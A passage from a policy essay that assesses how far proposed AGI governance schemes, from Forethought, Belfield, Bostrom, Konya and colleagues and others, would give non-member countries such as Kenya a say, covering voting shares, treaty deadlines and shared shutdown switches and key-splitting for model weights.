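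Forethought concedes that its plan's list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, it repeats the admission and defends the arrangement as perhaps the best the United States would accept. In another footnote, the author says he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the piece. He now thinks it more likely that any intelligence explosion will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If he is right on both points, there is less reason to give anyone a monopoly.

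Belfield's allied project would be looser still. He expects the US government to notify and consult its allies, then decide without a vote. It would have to keep most of them fairly content, because they could withdraw. This would do little for a country that has no contribution to withdraw.

### What non-members would get

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a non-member stays in good standing if it trains no model above 10^27 operations without permission and does not attack any member. In return, it gets its share of the profits, paid access to some models, the right to trade in AI-developed products, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

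Kenya would own roughly 0.07% of the equity. If the project earned $10 trillion a year in profit, Kenyans would get about $115 each and Americans about $15,000 each. The Americans would have paid for their shares, so some difference is reasonable, and $115 a year would matter to many Kenyans. But it would still be a small return for giving up any chance of building AGI themselves.

Kenya could also try to buy a seat on the project's board. The project might have to raise $1 trillion, the amount Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade if present trends continue. A seat would then cost more than $10 billion, or roughly 8% of Kenya's annual GDP. The United States could still outvote all the other board members combined.

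A country that loses its good standing loses everything on the list, even the promise about its sovereignty, along with all other AI-related trade. The founders decide who is in good standing, using the two-thirds of the vote they already hold. They would make a rule for Kenya, judge whether Kenya had obeyed it and impose the penalty, while Kenyans had no effective vote at any stage. Once AI does most of the world's work, a country shut out of AI trade would have few decent options left, so even Miller should regard the threat as coercive. The plan therefore fails both the all-subjected principle and the all-affected principle.

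On self-determination, the guarantee is better than none, but it is weak because only the stronger party can enforce it. The treaty could improve it by making the promise unconditional, except in self-defence, and by letting judges whom the founders did not appoint decide who is in good standing.

### Five years after AGI

Forethought intends the arrangement to be temporary. The parties would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

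Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. According to Forethought, the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from its partners, which meant some European support. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. The parties renegotiated, as they had promised, and from 1973 the new terms capped the American share at 40% and added an assembly with one vote per country.

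But the United States gave up that power under conditions that may not hold for AGI. It expected its technological lead to shrink, and it accepted less influence later in exchange for a quick agreement and control over the early choices. It also needed other countries to build ground stations, or at least to allow them. A country or company leading in AGI might gain a larger advantage every month and stop needing partners. Forethought itself leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

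The deadline is also too late if progress is fast. A project that achieves a decisive advantage within a year of AGI would have at least four more years before it had to agree to new terms. If people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides, so whoever appoints the committee has some control over when the five years begin. Because amendments need two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block any new terms it disliked.

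The draft does not specify what happens if the parties miss the deadline, which may be its most important term. If the old terms continue, the United States has little reason to agree to terms that are worse for it. If its share fell automatically to 40%, or the project had to stop training new models, the others would have something to bargain with. Another note in Forethought's series proposes holding talks earlier. Once AI crossed a set threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and bring other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very short for drafting treaties, but the other countries might still have some leverage.

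### Buying a vote

Under Bostrom's plan, open global investment, one or more companies build AGI under the host nation's laws, and people and governments everywhere may buy shares. The plan needs no new treaty. In one version, a single company has three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone may buy the 1-vote shares. The 10-vote and 1,000-vote shares might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties.

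Bostrom chose these numbers only for illustration, but they can separate ownership from control almost completely. If 90% of the shares are in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, the third class has about 85% of the votes, and the ordinary shareholders in the first class have less than 8%.

Bostrom argues that share ownership would still be more equal than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of influence against the cumulative share of people, ordered from least to most influential.

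For a project that the United States owns and Americans control equally, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises in a straight line to 100% over the last 4.2%. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the coefficient is 0.958. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Nobody has measured that figure precisely. He infers it from a coefficient of 0.89 for all wealth, reasoning that financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth.

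The comparison is fair within limits, and it counts against defending nationalization as the more inclusive choice. But the measure doesn't account for who has the influence. An Indian national project would score about 0.82, better than Bostrom's plan, because India has almost 18% of the world's people, yet few Americans or Kenyans would feel better represented by it. The measure also counts votes rather than power. If outsiders bought all the shares for sale in Forethought's plan, and each group divided its holding equally among its people, the coefficient would be about 0.60, but the United States would still win every ordinary vote.

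Distributing influence by wealth is also a poor way to answer a claim based on what people have at stake. Someone who earns $80,000 and invests 1% of it buys 40 times as many votes as someone who earns $2,000 and does the same, even when the poorer person has as much at stake or more. Shares do give people votes in proportion to their stake in the company's profits, but an investor may therefore use those votes to support charging Kenyans a high price for a malaria cure.

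Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under a national project or a privately held company. He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own, and mentions a fund under UN control. These are reasonable replies. A large fund that voted on behalf of everyone would come much closer to the all-affected principle than individual shareholding would. But somebody would have to pay for it, and the price of the shares would rise as AGI came nearer.

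Small investors also rarely vote directly. Bostrom notes that three American asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest US companies. He compares these managers to elected representatives, but small investors mostly choose a fund for its costs and returns, and few could name the person who votes their shares.

The all-subjected principle gives no more support to selling votes, because people who cannot afford a project's shares are no less subject to its commands. The effect on self-determination depends largely on whether there is one company or several, and Bostrom takes no position on that. Kenya can change suppliers if there are several, but if there is only one, the host nation might help it by holding back its competitors, which would bring the company closer to being a controlling project. Like Forethought, Bostrom intends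 his plan only for the period before full superintelligence.

The proposal in Bostrom's paper most useful to outsiders would give each of several countries a cryptographic key, a secret code for signing messages that nobody else can forge. Data centres would run only while they received enough signed messages. If 30 countries held keys and the centres needed 11 messages, at least 20 countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the centres down. Bostrom proposes this to protect foreign investors from an American seizure of the company. It could also protect people who own no shares, if their governments had keys too.

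### Asking everyone

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) bases its proposal on individuals instead of states or shares. It defines the will of humanity as everyone's considered preferences among all possible futures, represented as an enormous table with a row for each person. It proposes estimating the table's contents through large-scale deliberation, with help from AI. A local government should follow the wishes of the people it affects, while a superintelligence that affected everyone should follow the wishes of all humanity. This is close to the all-affected principle, and the woman in Nairobi could take part herself instead of through a government or by owning shares.

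Somebody still has to turn the table into a decision, and the result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose 55% of people would slightly prefer to build AGI now, while 45% badly want to wait because they fear for their lives. Majority rule would favor building it, but a rule that took account of how much people cared might favor waiting. Konya and colleagues explicitly take no position on how to combine preferences, so the voting rule remains undecided, as in MAGIC. Somebody also has to choose which futures to ask people about.

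The results also would not bind the project, so people under its power would be heard and perhaps considered, but could not block its decisions. Kenya's own affairs would be safe from the majority only if the project respected the distinction between local and worldwide matters. Letting the project's own AI summarise everyone's views would also be unwise, because the project could then control the account of what people had said. Konya and colleagues want the results to be an open public good, which would at least let outsiders see when the project ignored the results. A treaty could go further and forbid major training runs without a worldwide assembly's approval.

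### Limiting what the project may decide

These designs mostly give outsiders a small role in a body with enormous power. The alternative is to reduce that power, which in Miller's terms means shrinking the project's scope. Kenya would need a vote much less if the project could sell it medicine but could not disarm it, stop it from buying elsewhere or choose its government.

One proposal is to narrow the project's monopoly. In another note in its series, Forethought argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and should promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Countries outside the project would depend on it less if they could still develop their own systems for hospitals and power grids. Forethought is unsure whether such a selective restriction is technically feasible. One difficulty is that a system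 that is good at science in general may also be good at AI research.

A treaty could also list things that the project may never do. Forethought's draft already suggests that the AI's constitution should not make it loyal to any single country or person. The list could also bar the project from governing non-members, settling a permanent political order, or using force abroad except in self-defence. Under the draft, however, members with two-thirds of the votes can amend anything, so the founders could remove every item on the list. Outsiders need the power to block such amendments, though Americans would still control the project's ordinary business.

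Limits of this kind do not reduce the risk of building AGI in the first place, since an accident could cause harm even if the project kept to its permitted activities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and proposes halting dangerous AI development everywhere until it can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to current, safe applications. If the agreement held, there would be no controlling project for outsiders to join. They would still need a say in how to enforce the halt and when to end it, because whoever could end it alone could also be the first to resume development.

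All these limits are hard to enforce. Belfield suggests an international agency that would check countries' AI rules, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass. That would put pressure on countries that import chips, but much less on the United States and its allies, which dominate the supply.

Physical controls might restrain the leader too. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country can use switches to shut down the data centres. The project also encrypts the model's weights and gives each founder a piece of the key, so that nobody can decrypt them unless six of the nine founders agree. The same method could include outsiders. If the nine founders and six groups of outside countries each held a piece, and decryption took any ten of the 15, the founders would always need at least one outside group.

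Such locks might not stop whoever physically controls a working data centre from copying the weights, because computers normally have to decrypt them to run the model. Forethought also concedes that the United States might refuse shared switches, and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own chips. A project with a decisive advantage could build new data centres without locks, so the locks would have to be in place before the first large training run, while the project still needed other countries' chips and machines.
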